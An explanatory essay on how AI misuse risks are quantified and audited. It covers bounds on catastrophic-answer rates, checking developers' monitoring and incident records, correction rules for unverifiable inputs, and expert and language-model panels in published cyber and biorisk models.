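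*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a method that makes this limit explicit. The researchers define a set of multi-turn conversations, sample from it, have a ChatGPT-based judge label the answers, and calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of a catastrophic answer. The bounds hold only for the kind of conversations they sampled, and only to the extent that the judge labels answers correctly.

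The judge matters because a judge who doesn't look hard enough can record zero failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm from medical treatments, recommends that before accepting a report of zero side effects, readers ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. For safeguards, the equivalent is to ask whether the judge would have noticed partial instructions spread over several answers.

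Some failure rates are too low to confirm just by repeating a test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that even rare failures will happen when people query models billions of times a day. If one answer in ten million were dangerous, a billion queries a day would produce 100 dangerous answers daily, yet a reviewer would need 30 million trials without a dangerous answer to support a claim that the rate was that low. The paper proposes a more efficient way to estimate such rates.

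### Reconstructing a number from records

Suppose a developer reports that it monitors 98% of its staff's use of a model. An auditor chooses which weeks to check and finds that the logs for 10% of use no longer exist. If 98% of the rest was monitored, she can confirm only 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%. That leaves 12% unconfirmed, six times the 2% that the developer reported as unmonitored. The logs may be missing for innocent reasons, but counting that use as monitored would reward poor record-keeping.

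Incident counts need a different correction, because a developer can count only the incidents it detected. An auditor can estimate how many it missed by planting harmless violations and seeing how many the developer catches. If a developer has recorded three incidents and catches 15 of 20 planted violations, the estimated total is about four incidents, but if it catches only two, the estimate is about 30. To check response times, the auditor can read the timestamps on old alerts and then stage an unannounced drill.

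Outside incident databases are a weak substitute. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers publicise successes and not failures, and that reports often don't record which tools were used or how much AI contributed. Developers' usage logs could show how attackers use a model, but someone outside the company would need access to them and a mandate to act. The participants also wanted risk modellers to write down the evidence behind each assumption, so that they would revise the affected numbers when a new model or kind of attack appeared, without waiting for a scheduled review.

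### Three rules for numbers nobody can check

When neither tests nor records can settle a number, a reviewer can replace it with a cautious bound. For a probability, the most cautious bound is 1. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) in effect uses this bound to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks. It assumes that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, on the grounds that even the best models remain vulnerable to people who get around their safeguards. In the four-input example, setting *p* to 1 gives 0.6 events a year.

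The objection is that the bounds are multiplied together. If a reviewer sets each of the four inputs at three times its best estimate, the total becomes 81 times as high, rising from 0.006 events a year to 0.49. Hardly any capable model would pass such a test, so decision-makers would learn to ignore it.

This is partly an arithmetic mistake, because all four inputs are unlikely to be at their worst together. Suppose each input has a 5% chance of exceeding three times its best estimate, and the errors are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). The total then has a 5% chance of exceeding 3^√4, or nine, times its best estimate, which is 0.054 events a year. If the errors all move together, the limit goes back to 81 times. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because an AI that gets better at one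 step of an attack usually gets better at the others too. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and somebody has to estimate the strength of each relation.

Even a high total risk estimate can leave out whole routes to harm, and using cautious inputs doesn't fix this. Participants in the workshop thought many current risk models give a lower bound on risk because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

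Another rule is to multiply the developer's number by a fixed factor for expected understatement. A regulator that thought developers typically report a fifth of the true failure rate would multiply by five. An honest developer that reported 1% would then be treated as having reported 5%, so next time it would report 0.2%. The correction then stops working, as it does when a reader adjusts for an expert's expected bias.

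Nobody knows the right correction factor either. When economists compared German banks' risk estimates with actual defaults, they found the estimates too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but by a factor of almost nine for the loans the banks rated safest. Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 would have left the estimates for those loans about six times too low. AI developers have no comparable record, and no published AI risk model appears to use a correction factor. Such a factor would do the least harm if applied to estimates that staff gave before they knew anybody would adjust them.

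The remaining rule is to take the number from outside experts, who have no shares in the developer but also don't know its systems.

The appropriate rule depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require upper bounds, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards. The effect of one change is easier to estimate than the total risk, as in nuclear regulation.

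### Who supplied the numbers in published models

Several research groups published quantitative models of AI risk in 2025 and 2026. Most of the people who supplied the probabilities were outsiders, and some of the probabilities did not come from people.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The researchers invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI. Seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The nine participants named in the paper came from government bodies, research institutes and security companies, and none worked for a frontier developer. One was also an author of the paper.

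The experts were shown a hacking puzzle and estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with help from an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They started from a 25% chance without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all the puzzles.

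The participants worked in two groups that saw the same material but drew different conclusions. One group thought a model that could solve hard puzzles would help criminals a lot, because many criminals have limited skills. The other thought real malware involves many connected problems that the puzzles leave out. After discussion, the first group's answers for the second-easiest puzzle ranged from 35% to 45%, while the other group's were all 27% or 28%. Some of the disagreement may have come from an underspecified question, since participants also asked how well defended the target was and how long the criminals had.

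For the larger study later that year, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study's author affiliations include universities, think tanks and security companies, but no frontier developer. The experts worked on only one of the study's nine attack scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, because each scenario required dozens of estimates and weeks or months of work.

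For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer as five imaginary security experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values. None of the researchers were from Anthropic, but its model supplied most of the estimates. Jackson and colleagues call this arrangement circular, because the tool that estimates the risk is built the same way as the systems under assessment, and its answers depend on how its developer trained it.

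Murray and colleagues could compare simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities widens the gap. If two are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, or about an eleventh of the human figure. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

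The human experts differed in how well they knew when to be unsure. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, with 1 being a perfect match, and the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8.

Other researchers have gone further in replacing people with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to estimate the probabilities in an argument that a system is safe. The copies' estimates matched outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus on a selected set of questions, but this is a limited test of how well they can estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also uses language models in place of a human panel.

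### What outsiders don't know

Outside experts know more about some dangers than others. In cybersecurity, they can draw on decades of attack records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biological weapons have no equivalent record, because people have almost never attempted sophisticated modern attacks with them. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, as well as biosecurity experts who can interpret a model's test scores.

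*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used the largest panel on this subject, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers chose the panelists for their knowledge of biology or their forecasting record, and the panelists can't learn from either how well a particular company's filters work.

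A later exercise suggests that sharing evidence helps forecasters agree. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record) predicted the result better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. Once the forecasters had seen the result and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range. This shows that some of their earlier disagreement came from missing information, though it doesn't prove that the new estimates were right.

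The forecasters also estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory skills, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The estimate links the risk of an outbreak, which reviewers can't measure, to a trial result that they can measure. The link is still a judgement, but if a developer and its reviewers agreed on it before the trial, neither could adjust it to suit the result.

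A developer could handle its own uncheckable numbers in a similar way. Staff and outsiders would estimate the same input separately, look at the same test results and logs, and then estimate it again. Suppose staff settle on a 0.05 chance that harm follows a safeguard failure, and outsiders settle on 0.2. If they agree on the other inputs, including a 1% failure rate, the developer would publish a range of 0.0015 to 0.006 events a year, and readers would know that the fourfold gap comes entirely from that one disagreement.
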